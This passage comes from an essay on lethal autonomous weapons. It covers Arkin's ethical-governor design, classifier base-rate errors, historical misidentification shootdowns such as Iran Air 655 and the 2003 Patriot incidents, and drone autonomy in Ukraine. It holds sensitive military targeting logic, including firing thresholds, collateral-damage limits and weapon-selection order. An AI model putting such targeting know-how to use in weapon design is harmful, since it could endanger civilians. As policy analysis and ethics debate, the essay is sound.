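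### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's group called its software an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a safe speed. The software sits between the program that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It can block an attack or change how the robot attacks, but it does not look for targets.

In the group's notation, $\rho$ is a response that the robot's control program proposes, and $P_{l\text{-unethical}}$ is the set of lethal responses that break a rule. The aim is that

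$$\rho \notin P_{l\text{-unethical}}$$

for every response the robot actually carries out. If a proposed attack belongs to the forbidden set, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means that the weapon does not fire.

The rules are logical statements called constraints, each of which is true or false of a given situation. The set $C_{\text{Forbidden}}$ holds prohibitions, which come from the laws of war or from the orders for the mission. The set $C_{\text{Obligate}}$ holds obligations, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. The prohibition on attacking cultural property, for instance, is roughly

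$$\text{TargetIdentified} \wedge \text{TargetNearCulturalLandmark}.$$

If both parts are true, the prohibition applies. The governor works through a proposed attack in this order:

1. People must already have authorised lethal force for the mission, and somebody must have accepted responsibility for it. There must also be a military need.
2. The sensors supply a pair $(p, \lambda)$ for each object, where $p$ is its class, such as "combatant", and $\lambda$ is how certain the classification is. If $\lambda$ falls below a threshold $\tau$ that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can try to get a better look.
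3. The governor checks every prohibition. A single one that applies stops the attack.
4. It then checks the obligations. At least one must apply, or the robot holds fire.
5. It looks for a weapon and a release point that keep civilian harm within a limit. If it finds none, the robot again holds fire.

Steps 2 to 4 come down to three conditions, all of which must hold:

$$\lambda \ge \tau, \qquad \forall c \in C_{\text{Forbidden}}: c \text{ is false}, \qquad \exists c \in C_{\text{Obligate}}: c \text{ is true}.$$

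The robot therefore holds its fire by default. Without orders to attack something, it would never fire, even at an enemy tank in an empty field. This is stricter than the law, which permits soldiers to attack a lawful target but does not require them to. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which rule it applied so that the operator or the planning software can try something else. If an enemy the robot has already identified surrenders or is wounded, the robot calls for friendly troops to take a prisoner.

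The limit in step 5 depends on the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. The governor allows no collateral damage at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and even a high amount at level 5. People assign the level, so they still do the hardest part of proportionality, which is deciding what a target is worth.

### A convoy beside a hospital

In one demonstration, the group took a simulated drone through all five steps. The drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, and it has found an enemy convoy inside an area where its orders allow attacks. A hospital is just west of the convoy, a crowded apartment building is to the north, and a parked taxi is to the south. The planners rated targets in the area at level 2.

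The sensors have identified the convoy with enough certainty, so the attack passes step 2. At step 3, no prohibition applies to the convoy itself. At step 4, an obligation applies because the orders require the drone to attack enemy convoys.

In step 5 the governor starts with the most effective weapon, the bomb, which the programmers gave a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy. It tries one release point after another. It rejects points where the blast would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids that, and points where it would damage the apartment building, because that is too much harm for a level 2 target. When the governor finds a point that spares both buildings, the drone drops the bomb, which may kill anyone in the taxi.

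The governor looks for the release point that minimises harm with one weapon, and tries a less effective weapon only if the first fails its checks. Because the bomb passed, the governor never tested a missile. Yet in the programmers' invented figures, the bomb endangered civilians within 2,000 feet and a missile only those within 20. The governor had found the least harmful place to drop the bomb, but a missile might have done less harm. A planner following the duty of precautions would want to compare the two.

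It isn't obvious how to fix this. The missile had only a 20 percent chance of success, so the drone might have had to fire several, or the convoy might have escaped. Programmers could easily make the governor compare all the weapons at once, but someone would first have to decide how much chance of success to give up to spare the people in the taxi. That choice is also built into the original design's search order, where a commander is unlikely to notice it.

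In the other demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and kept the drone from firing. American commanders in Afghanistan had made much the same decision in 2006, when a drone filmed a large group of suspected Taliban fighters at a funeral and the rules of engagement protected the cemetery. People can also follow such a rule, at least when they are watching from a safe distance.

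Both demonstrations took place entirely in simulation, and the group made up the weapon statistics and the limits on harm. The simulation also supplied the governor with the hospital's location and the fact that the convoy was hostile, which a real drone would have to work out from its sensors. The group called accurate identification in the confusion of battle a major assumption of its research, and the argument from accuracy concerns whether sensors can achieve it. The prototype showed that a program can apply written rules to facts it already has. Arkin described the work as "baby-steps" and said it was not ready for the field.

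The design partly answers one philosophical objection. According to Kinne and Stojanov's summary, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that just war theory rests on absolute rules, while robots could reason only about consequences. The governor has absolute rules, since no military advantage can outweigh a prohibition at step 3. It weighs consequences only afterwards, among the attacks that remain.

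### Mercy and criminal orders

Besides anger and fear, soldiers feel empathy and compassion, which can lead them to spare someone. Kinne and Stojanov object that Arkin neglects these emotions. Arkin himself cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 percent of the American soldiers he interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy during an engagement, although 80 percent had had the opportunity. Historians have since cast serious doubt on Marshall's figures. Arkin presents them as a sign of how hard it is to turn people into fighters, but if they are even roughly right, a great many people survived because soldiers had a reluctance to kill that a robot would not have.

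Arkin could answer that his standard is obedience to the law, which protects civilians and does not require mercy towards enemy fighters. Programmers can also write some mercy into the rules, as his group did for the wounded and those who surrender, but only for cases they have thought of. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens made a related argument in his 2012 reply, *The Case Against Robotic Warfare*, that a machine might meet the moral standard in its program but, unlike a person, could never exceed it. Arkin (2020) more or less concedes this in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, where he writes that "robots will not be heroes". His case assumes that fewer crimes would more than make up for the loss of heroism. The Army's survey can't test that assumption, because its published results cover soldiers' misconduct but not the shots they chose not to take.

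Obedience is a more serious problem. Arkin lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, and several have little to do with losing one's temper, including genocidal thinking, punishing a population to make it comply, and calculating that the deaths will help win the war. He says these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody should build them into a robot. But the commander who gives the robot its orders may think in these ways.

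Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz develop the historical side of this argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). Some of the worst killing in history was systematic and did not depend on rage. They argue that autonomous weapons would intensify the moral dangers of systematic killing by encouraging users to devalue their targets and by weakening users' sense of moral agency. On this view, the calm that Arkin values in a machine does not protect against atrocity and may make it easier to organise.

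The massacre at My Lai in 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, gives some support to both sides. The unit had recently lost men to mines and booby traps, which fits Arkin's account of revenge. But an officer also ordered soldiers to shoot villagers. Some refused, and a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between the troops and a group of villagers and got them out. A robot that felt no anger might not have killed villagers without orders, but it would have carried out the officer's order unless it had something like the governor.

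A robot with the governor might have refused more reliably than a frightened conscript. Arkin's design stores the laws of war in a permanent memory, and changing them takes the permission of two people. This is a sensible precaution against one rogue officer, but it offers little protection against a government that controls both people. The design also lets people mark a rule as inactive, partly so that operators can override it. Even with every rule in force, a commander could have the software classify all men of a certain age as combatants, and the prohibition on attacking civilians would then never apply to them.

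The disagreement is largely about whether troops commit most wrongful killings against orders or under them. If most are against orders, obedient robots would save lives. If most are ordered, replacing soldiers with obedient robots removes the people who might have refused. A regime could also change every robot's software at once, whereas it has to persuade or frighten soldiers one by one. The share of killings that are ordered surely varies from one army to another, so it is hard to defend the weapons in general by pointing to the conduct of the best-disciplined forces.

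Arkin assumes that armies will eventually deploy such robots, so the sensible course is to make the robots behave well. Tonkens also disputed this assumption. According to Kinne and Stojanov, Tonkens replied that the creation of such robots is not inevitable, that they would not necessarily make war more ethical, and that there are other ways to deal with unethical conduct. The training results from Iraq are evidence for that last point.

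### Distance without autonomy

Much of what Arkin promises would come from taking the soldier out of danger, and remote control already does that. The operator of an armed drone can sit thousands of kilometres away. If the drone approaches a suspicious man and he turns out to have a bomb, the army loses only a machine. The operator therefore has no more need than a robot to shoot first, and a human still decides on each shot.

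| Benefit Arkin expects | With a remote operator | With an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| No shooting in self-defence | Yes | Yes |
| No anger or revenge | In part | Yes |
| No bending of evidence to fit expectations | No | Only if the software is good |
| A record of abuses | Yes, and it needs no weapon | Yes, and it needs no weapon |

Arkin replies that distance brings its own danger, which he calls "numbed killing", because people who kill from far away can pretend that their victims are not human beings. But Kinne and Stojanov cite studies in which at least some drone crew members were not numb. Crews suffered post-traumatic stress at rates equal to or lower than those of other troops, and they often felt deep unease about the killing they had watched on their screens.

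A better argument for Arkin is that remote crews also make terrible mistakes. In February 2010 a drone crew in Nevada was watching a convoy in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, that seemed to threaten American troops nearby. Helicopters attacked it and killed as many as 23 civilians. Military investigators found that the crew had ignored or played down signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. Distance had removed the crew's fear for their own lives, but not the scenario fulfilment: they expected an attack on their comrades and interpreted the pictures to fit.

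Autonomy might help with mistakes of that kind, but only if the software could tell families from fighters in the same pictures. The Iraq survey cannot show whether it would help, because it covered soldiers and Marines deployed in Iraq, not remote crews. Autonomy also has military advantages, since an enemy can jam a radio link and each remotely controlled weapon needs an operator. Those advantages may well persuade armies, but they are unrelated to humane conduct.

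### Arkin's support for a moratorium

Arkin wanted limits on such weapons, though people sometimes cite him as though he wanted them in use now. In his 2013 essay, he called an outright ban premature but supported the moratorium that Heyns had proposed to the Human Rights Council that year, so that the technology would have to meet international standards before anyone considered deploying it. He also wanted armies to confine the robots to narrow situations and use them alongside soldiers. In *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, a guest post for IEEE Spectrum, he advised campaigners to seek a moratorium instead of a ban, though he found even a moratorium hard to imagine.

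By 2020 Arkin was saying more bluntly that armies should not release the robots until the machines have demonstrated humanitarian benefits, and that states should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians. He has argued elsewhere that if it can, there may even be a moral duty to use it, much as Human Rights Watch once urged armies to use precision-guided bombs in cities.

Arkin doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, which he compares to Pope Innocent II's attempt to ban the crossbow in 1139. The same doubt applies to the moratorium he supports, which would have to be enforced against the same governments for as long as the research takes. A moratorium would also need an agreed way to decide when a robot had done better than soldiers, and nobody has yet settled whether a test can measure that.

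## The argument from accuracy: telling fighters from civilians

A weapon's speed and lack of emotion protect civilians only if it can tell them from fighters. Arkin's governor got that information from a simulation, but a real weapon has to work it out from its sensors. The third premise of the life-saving argument is that machines can do this at least as well as people. That is probably true of identifying a missile over the open sea, but it is harder to defend for people in a village, partly for reasons that even perfect cameras would not remove.

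### From a sensor reading to a shot

A weapon's camera records an image as a grid of numbers that represent the light at each point. To train a program to recognise objects in such images, engineers show it thousands of images that people have labelled and adjust it until its answers mostly match the labels. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* gives "military truck" and "person" as typical labels. The trained program, called a classifier, gives each new object a score, say between 0 and 1, for how closely it resembles the examples of a class. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the weapon treats the object as a target.

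The labels used to train the software already involve a legal decision about who may be attacked. Being a person does not make someone a lawful target, so a weapon that looks for "persons" could recognise every one correctly and still kill civilians. To comply with the legal principle of distinction between fighters and civilians, the software would have to recognise fighters, and somebody would have to supply thousands of pictures in which fighters look different from everybody else.

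In practice the scores of the two groups overlap. A farmer with a spade on his shoulder may score higher than a fighter half hidden behind a wall. Lowering the threshold catches more of the half-hidden fighters but also flags more farmers, while raising it spares farmers but misses more fighters. Changing the threshold can't reduce both errors at once, but better sensors and training can, by shrinking the overlap. Whoever sets the threshold has to make a moral and military judgement about how many farmers to endanger for each extra fighter caught, before anybody knows who will be in front of the camera.

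### The same classifier in two places

In an invented example, a classifier detects 95 percent of fighters and wrongly flags only 2 percent of civilians. It is used in a district with 100 fighters and 4,900 civilians. It flags 95 of the fighters and 98 of the civilians, so about half of the people it flags are civilians.

In general, if $b$ is the share of fighters in the population, $s$ the share of fighters the classifier detects and $f$ the share of civilians it wrongly flags, then

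$$\text{civilian share of those flagged} = \frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}.$$

If the same classifier is used on a front line where 1 person in 2 is a fighter, it flags 2,375 fighters and 50 civilians among 5,000 people. The civilian share of those flagged falls to 2 percent with no change to the software. The table adds two other thresholds, again with invented error rates.

| Threshold | Fighters detected | Civilians wrongly flagged | Civilian share of those flagged, if 1 in 50 is a fighter | Civilian share of those flagged, if 1 in 2 is a fighter |
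|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% |
| Middle | 95% | 2% | 51% | 2% |
| Low | 99% | 10% | 83% | 9% |

Even on the cautious setting, the system misses 30 of the 100 fighters in the district where fighters are few, and about one in eight of the people it flags there is a civilian.

People can misread the score in the same way. Suppose engineers trained the software on equal numbers of pictures of fighters and civilians, and that among those pictures a score of 0.95 meant a 95 percent chance that the person was a fighter. In a place where 1 person in 50 is a fighter, the same score means a chance of about 28 percent.

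A sniper with the same error rates would shoot the same number of civilians, so the example is an argument against any person or machine firing on appearance alone where fighters are rare. More information helps both. A second check with the same error rates would cut the 98 wrongly flagged civilians to about 2 and still flag 90 of the fighters, provided its mistakes were independent of the first check's. Software that looks twice at the same spade from the same angle will mostly repeat its mistake. Someone who telephones the village police may also make mistakes, but probably different ones.

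### The case for machines

The fullest official case is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Geneva talks. It lists five ways in which the technology could protect civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- software that makes commanders more aware of civilians nearby
- better forecasts of what a weapon will do
- automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement of targets
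- robots and sensors that reduce the need to fire at once in self-defence

The American delegation repeated the list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020). Most of the items on it, such as a bomb that disarms itself or a program that spots a hospital on drone video, would work just as well if a human decided when to fire.

Only the fourth item directly concerns a weapon that picks its own target, and most of its examples are about guidance. The best known is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which American aircraft attacked with hundreds of bombs over seven years before a few laser-guided ones brought it down. The paper also points out that an accurate weapon can carry a smaller warhead. Michael Horowitz makes a similar comparison with earlier, less precise bombing, and the history supports him. After the Second World War, the US Strategic Bombing Survey found that only about a fifth of the bombs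 aimed at precision targets had fallen within 1,000 feet of the aiming point.

Compared with that record, almost any guided weapon spares civilians. But armies that could afford autonomous weapons today would mostly be replacing guided weapons fired by people, and the old bombing figures don't show which is better. The figures also measure only whether a weapon hits its chosen target. In May 1999, American guided bombs accurately hit a building in Belgrade that planners had selected by mistake. It was the Chinese embassy, and three people died.

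In one of the American paper's examples, the weapon does choose its targets. The CBU-105 is a bomb that releases smaller munitions, each with sensors to find a tank or armoured vehicle. An older cluster bomb scatters its munitions over the whole area, regardless of what is there. If an army would otherwise use the older bomb, letting the weapon choose could well save lives, at least where the vehicles in the area are military.

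The best evidence about human mistakes comes from Larry Lewis, who analysed American operations for the research organisation CNA (2018). He found that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In these cases, soldiers aimed at civilians they mistook for fighters, rather than hitting bystanders while attacking a real enemy.

In May 2011, soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a ridge from which the enemy had attacked before. The post had been attacked every day of the previous week. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers opened fire, killing one girl and wounding four, aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles and carrying it in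 their headscarves.

In another case, a farmer climbed out of a ditch after a firefight with something in his hand, and an American sniper killed him. Soldiers also misidentify their own side. Friendly fire caused 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, in the major combat phase of the Iraq war in 2003.

These cases show that a human trigger does not guarantee good identification. Heller (2023) objects that critics of autonomous weapons tend to imagine a soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. But the figure of one half is the share of casualties that came from misidentification, not a human error rate. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of times soldiers looked at a civilian and correctly held their fire. The figure also does not show that software would have done better on that ridge. A classifier would not have been expecting an attack after a bad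 week, which might have helped, but it would still have had to recognise a sickle on a girl's back from the next ridge.

Lewis draws a different lesson from the one that supporters of autonomous weapons might like. From 2009, commanders in Afghanistan did some of the work in advance, studying normal daily life in an area and placing snipers so that troops would need fewer bombs. The people at the trigger then had fewer hard decisions to make in a hurry, and civilian casualties fell without apparent harm to the missions.

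He also found that good sensors don't always protect civilians. Drones in Afghanistan had high-resolution cameras and precise weapons, yet in one period their strikes led to civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. He blames the process around the drones, including a complicated chain of command and poor exchange of information, and thinks their reputation for precision made the forces careless. Before the 2010 attack on the Uruzgan convoy, for example, analysts watching the video had reported children, but the drone crew never passed this on to the troops who decided to attack. A better classifier would not have fixed this, because the crew already had the information.

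He still does not rule out autonomous weapons. He suggests that armies first use them where targets are easy to tell apart, and says that if the weapons make fewer mistaken attacks, the duty of precautions might even require their use.

### What a picture leaves out

The law of war protects a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. It also protects a farmer who keeps a rifle against thieves, but his neighbour becomes a lawful target if he lies in wait for a patrol with the same kind of rifle. A person's legal status can therefore depend on what he is doing and intends to do, and it can change within seconds with little change in his appearance.

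The sensor data limits how accurate a classifier can be. Suppose a farmer and his neighbour, who is a fighter, look identical to the sensor. Any threshold then flags both men or neither, so the software must be wrong about one of them. More training pictures do not help, because the picture lacks the information needed to tell the two men apart. A longer film might contain it, if it shows one of them walking off towards his sheep.

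Soldiers cannot see intentions either. They have to guess, and in Kunar the girls were victims of a wrong guess. But soldiers can look for the missing information by shouting a warning, asking an interpreter or remembering that it is harvest time. Those in Kunar might have learned the truth from the district police, who told them about the casualties an hour later. An engineer could give a weapon some of these abilities, for example by adding a loudspeaker, but the weapon would then also have to interpret a man's response to an order shouted in a foreign language.

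An enemy also has good reason to confuse the classifier. In 2003 some Iraqi forces fought without uniforms and misused the Red Crescent emblem, which deceived people and would deceive software at least as easily. Once fighters learn which features a weapon treats as civilian, they will copy them. Civilians can try to mislead the software too. Residents of the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia have hung plastic sheets over gas tanks so that drones will not recognise the shape, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*. It is unclear whether the sheets work, but if they do, an army should be able to hide its fuel tanks the same way.

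A measured error rate holds only in conditions like those of the test. Smoke, snow, new camouflage or the clothes of another country can change how people look to the sensor, and the software may still give high confidence scores. If the share of civilians it wrongly flags rose from 2 to 6 percent in the district where 1 in 50 people is a fighter, about three quarters of those flagged would be civilians. People also do worse in unfamiliar places, but they are more likely than the software to notice that something is odd.

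### Open sky and city street

Ramos recounts in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that in August 2009 his platoon of US Army Rangers had been fighting for twenty hours in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two fellow Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

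Ramos wants a person to make the decision, at least in close combat on the ground. He accepts that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day, but he would use it to inform the person's decision.

His reason is that the sky is fairly empty and orderly, so sensors can pick out what is in it, whereas a street in a city at war is full of rubble, burned-out vehicles and civilians who move unpredictably. The enemy also tries to blend in. A child crouching at the roadside might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. Soldiers judge such a scene from behaviour and context, which he says software cannot do because it only computes.

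The contrast fits the base-rate example well, but it less clearly supports his stronger claim that artificial intelligence is structurally unable to replace human judgement in close combat. Software might learn a good deal about behaviour and context from enough film, and in his own story human judgement failed despite plenty of information. The story does support a system in which people and software catch each other's mistakes, if they can be made to work together.

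An aircraft is easy to detect in an empty sky, but it can still be hard to tell whose it is. In April 2003 a Patriot battery in Iraq classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile while an early-warning aircraft was reporting it as friendly. The operator switched the battery to its operating mode, and a few seconds later the system fired automatically and killed the pilot. People have made similar mistakes. In 1994, during Operation Provide Comfort, two American fighter pilots mistook two American helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing 26 people.

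A better dividing line may be how much people know about the target in advance, which is the line *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, draws. The embassy bombing should have involved little uncertainty, since the intended building was known and could not move. The helicopters were moving and unknown, and the article considers such engagements beyond autonomous weapons for now. On this view, a drone sent to destroy a particular radar station is a better candidate for autonomy than one sent to look for suspicious men, whether or not there are buildings nearby.

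### What the war in Ukraine shows

Ukrainian drone pilots often lose their radio link just before impact, because the Russians jam it or because a steep dive points the antenna away from its satellite. Many drones therefore have a "target lock". Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes how it works in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot finds a target on the video and marks it. The software then keeps the target in view and steers the drone into it if the link fails.

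Automatic guidance seems to raise hit rates considerably. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that it increases the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. These are round wartime estimates, and no controlled trial supports them. But Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* describes drones such as the Bumblebee, which can finish an attack by themselves after a person picks the target, as less accurate than skilled pilots.

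Both claims can be true. Suppose a skilled pilot hits 80 percent of targets when the link holds and none when it fails, while the software hits 60 percent either way. The software alone does better than the pilot alone once jamming cuts more than a quarter of the links. A target lock does better than either, because the pilot flies until the link fails and the software then takes over.

A better target lock may benefit civilians, since fewer drones would crash in the wrong place after losing their link, and an army that needs one drone instead of five to hit a target sets off fewer explosions. But the hit rate only measures how often drones reach what the pilot marked. If the pilot marks a family's car, a better lock makes the family more likely to die.

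Some drones also look for targets themselves. Teslova (2026), in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, reports that Ukraine sends Hornet drones towards a rough area, sometimes over 100 miles away, where software directs them onto any Russian military targets they find. An expert at the defence publisher Janes said that developers had trained the software on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Zhluktenko describes the same drone as having a target lock, and says that people still play a significant part in choosing the targets of every system now in use. The drone may have more than one mode, or the two men may mean different things by "choosing".

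Both armies say they keep a human in the loop in their wider targeting systems, a claim outsiders cannot easily check. Marina Miron, a researcher at King's College London quoted in *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, said it was "impossible to find out" how far this was true.

Neither description of the Hornet includes the number of non-military vehicles it hits, which is the figure that matters most for civilians. Trucks on a supply road far behind the front are probably easier to identify correctly than people in a village, but civilians drive trucks too. One expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that if a drone is sent 200 kilometres on its own, an error on the way could endanger civilians or its own side. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman says in the same article that such software compares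 camera images with stored examples and does not understand the situation as an operator does.

The Russian strike on the gas station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 shows why accuracy in choosing a target and accuracy in hitting it should be measured separately. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Ukrainian specialists read the code on an unencrypted module and concluded that its makers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks, among other objects. One drone expert said the training took place in virtual reality. If the specialists are right, the software may have correctly identified a propane tank. The drone then missed the tank and exploded against the wall of a building next door. The gravest error came earlier, when people trained a weapon to look for something found at ordinary gas stations.

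The evidence has gaps. The drone's missing control antenna proves little by itself, because the drone could have been following a preprogrammed route. Some of the physical evidence comes from two other drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Bondar said that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such self-targeting software killing civilians.

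Even according to the Ukrainian account, the software selected an object, and the people died because they were near it. No public evidence from Ukraine confirms that a weapon selected a human target by itself. The best-known earlier claim is from Libya, where a UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had pursued retreating fighters and could attack without a data link. The panel did not establish that any drone had selected a person in that mode. Investigators who recover a drone's computer may learn which objects its software could recognise. To show that it selected a particular person, they would probably need the record of that flight, which the explosion tends to destroy.

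## How human and machine errors combine

Software and soldiers both misidentify people. An obvious remedy is to have the machine pick out a target and a person decide whether to fire, in the hope that the person will stop the machine's mistakes. Whether this protects anyone depends on how often the person stops them.

### What a second check removes

Suppose a machine selects 100 targets and 2 of them are wrong. If a person examines each one and independently catches 80 percent of the mistakes, 0.4 wrongful shots remain on average. If the person mostly defers to the machine and catches 10 percent, 1.8 remain. With $m$ for the machine's wrongful selections and $c$ for the share of them that the person catches,

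$$\text{wrongful shots remaining} = m\,(1-c).$$

The catch rate $c$ is the share of the machine's mistakes that people catch. Someone who approves everything is right 98 times in 100 but catches none of the mistakes. The mistakes are also likely to be hard cases, such as a spade that looks like a rifle, which a person looking at the same picture may well get wrong too. Petrov could doubt his satellites partly because he had separate evidence from ground radar.

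A human check also lets some targets escape while the person decides, and the person refuses some shots that would have been lawful. In the table, which uses invented figures, the delay prevents 2 percent of the 98 valid shots however carefully the person checks, and a careful person wrongly refuses another 3 percent.

| Check | Wrongful shots remaining | Wrongful shots prevented | Valid shots lost |
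|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Person defers | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Person checks carefully | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

The careful check stops about three valid shots for every wrongful one, and the deferential check stops about ten. An army hunting trucks could easily accept the careful check's ratio, but a ship's crew under missile attack might not, since one stopped shot could let a missile through.

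The table also assumes that the machine stays the same. Engineers might loosen its threshold because a person will be checking. If it then gets 10 selections in 100 wrong, the careful person still lets through 2 wrongful shots, as many as the original machine would have fired with nobody watching, and the person who defers lets through 9.

In this model, the person can only refuse a shot, so adding a human check to a given machine cannot increase the number of wrongful shots. But people who help choose the target can introduce their own mistakes.

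### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas airport, which the military also used. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays them to the crew. About seven minutes after takeoff, the captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes.

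The first error was misidentifying the aircraft. Aircraft carry transponders, radios that answer a query with a code. A sailor saw a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The airliner never sent that code. His equipment picked up replies from a particular distance, which he had to adjust by hand. He had left it set to the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so he may have received the code of a military aircraft on the ground. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, but nobody else disputed the F-14 report.

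The second error concerned altitude. Rogers had said he would fire at 20 nautical miles, but he waited. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another sailor began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. The tapes show it climbing throughout, past 12,000 feet. The captain's air-defence adviser could have seen the climb on his console but did not check, and the large screens could not display altitude in real time. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

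The investigators thought that stress and scenario fulfilment had distorted what the crew reported. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a distant American jet. When Rogers asked about 4474, someone correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 inquiry had ruled out a mix-up of tracks, but its timeline records that someone on Vincennes called up track 4474 for five seconds and that the jet was flying at 448 knots. If the later account is right, the fatal report was accurate, but it described the American jet because Rogers was still using the airliner's old track number.

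Supporters of autonomy can fairly point out that the machine's altitude data were correct and the people got it wrong. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported this interpretation before the Navy had published anything. The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

An automatic Aegis would not necessarily have spared the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking and that people still had to judge this. Software would have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft that flew towards the ship and ignored warnings. Local guidance at the time labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so a program that followed it might well have fired. Crowe also doubted that the false report of a descent had settled the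 captain's decision, although General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it might have been pivotal.

Defenders of human judgement can point to the captain of the frigate USS Sides, who was watching the same aircraft and judged it harmless. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he took it for an airliner, but he assumed that the crew of Vincennes had better information and did not pass his assessment on. He had independently reached the right answer, but deference to a better radar kept it from the captain of Vincennes.

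### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer misclassified a Royal Air Force Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's crew compounded the error by launching an interceptor, which killed both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how several small failures combined. The Patriot battery's computer recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight path and the lack of a transponder reply. People had set its criteria to cover missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not indicate. The battery could query aircraft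 in an encrypted mode, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used.

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery. The summary's term for this, "autonomous" operation, means that the battery was working largely alone, not that it fired by itself.

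The crew had about a minute to decide, long enough to ask a question, but they had poor links to anyone who could answer it. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and given little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. American investigators concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

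Less than two weeks later, a Patriot battery shot down the US Navy jet, an F/A-18, with even less of a human check. The operator had made the weapon ready by changing the battery's mode but had not decided to shoot at that aircraft, so no human triggered that specific shot.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shootdowns. Patriot batteries had engaged nine ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The board described the operating procedure as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. The two shootdowns amount to about 1 in 20,000 sorties. But friendly fire made up 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, according to the US Army Research Laboratory, because there were so few real targets.

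Critics of automation cite these cases because trained people were present both times and did not stop the software's error. Supporters can answer that people wrote the loose criteria, and that better software and a working transponder would have prevented the Tornado's loss. They can also point out that Patriot stopped at least eight of the nine missiles and that the ninth did no damage, a much clearer record than in 1991. But the crew that shot down the Tornado had a human trigger, and anyone who wants one as a safeguard has to account for that.

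The board wanted operators to have more control, which would require the right skills. Some of those skills had "atrophied" over 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A decade after the shootdowns, the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) still judged Patriot training inadequate for complex engagements. *Patriot Wars*, a report for the think tank CNAS by a psychologist who first worked with the system in the late 1970s, contrasts this record with official hopes that human-machine teams would transform warfare.

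### Gettysburg and Kuwait

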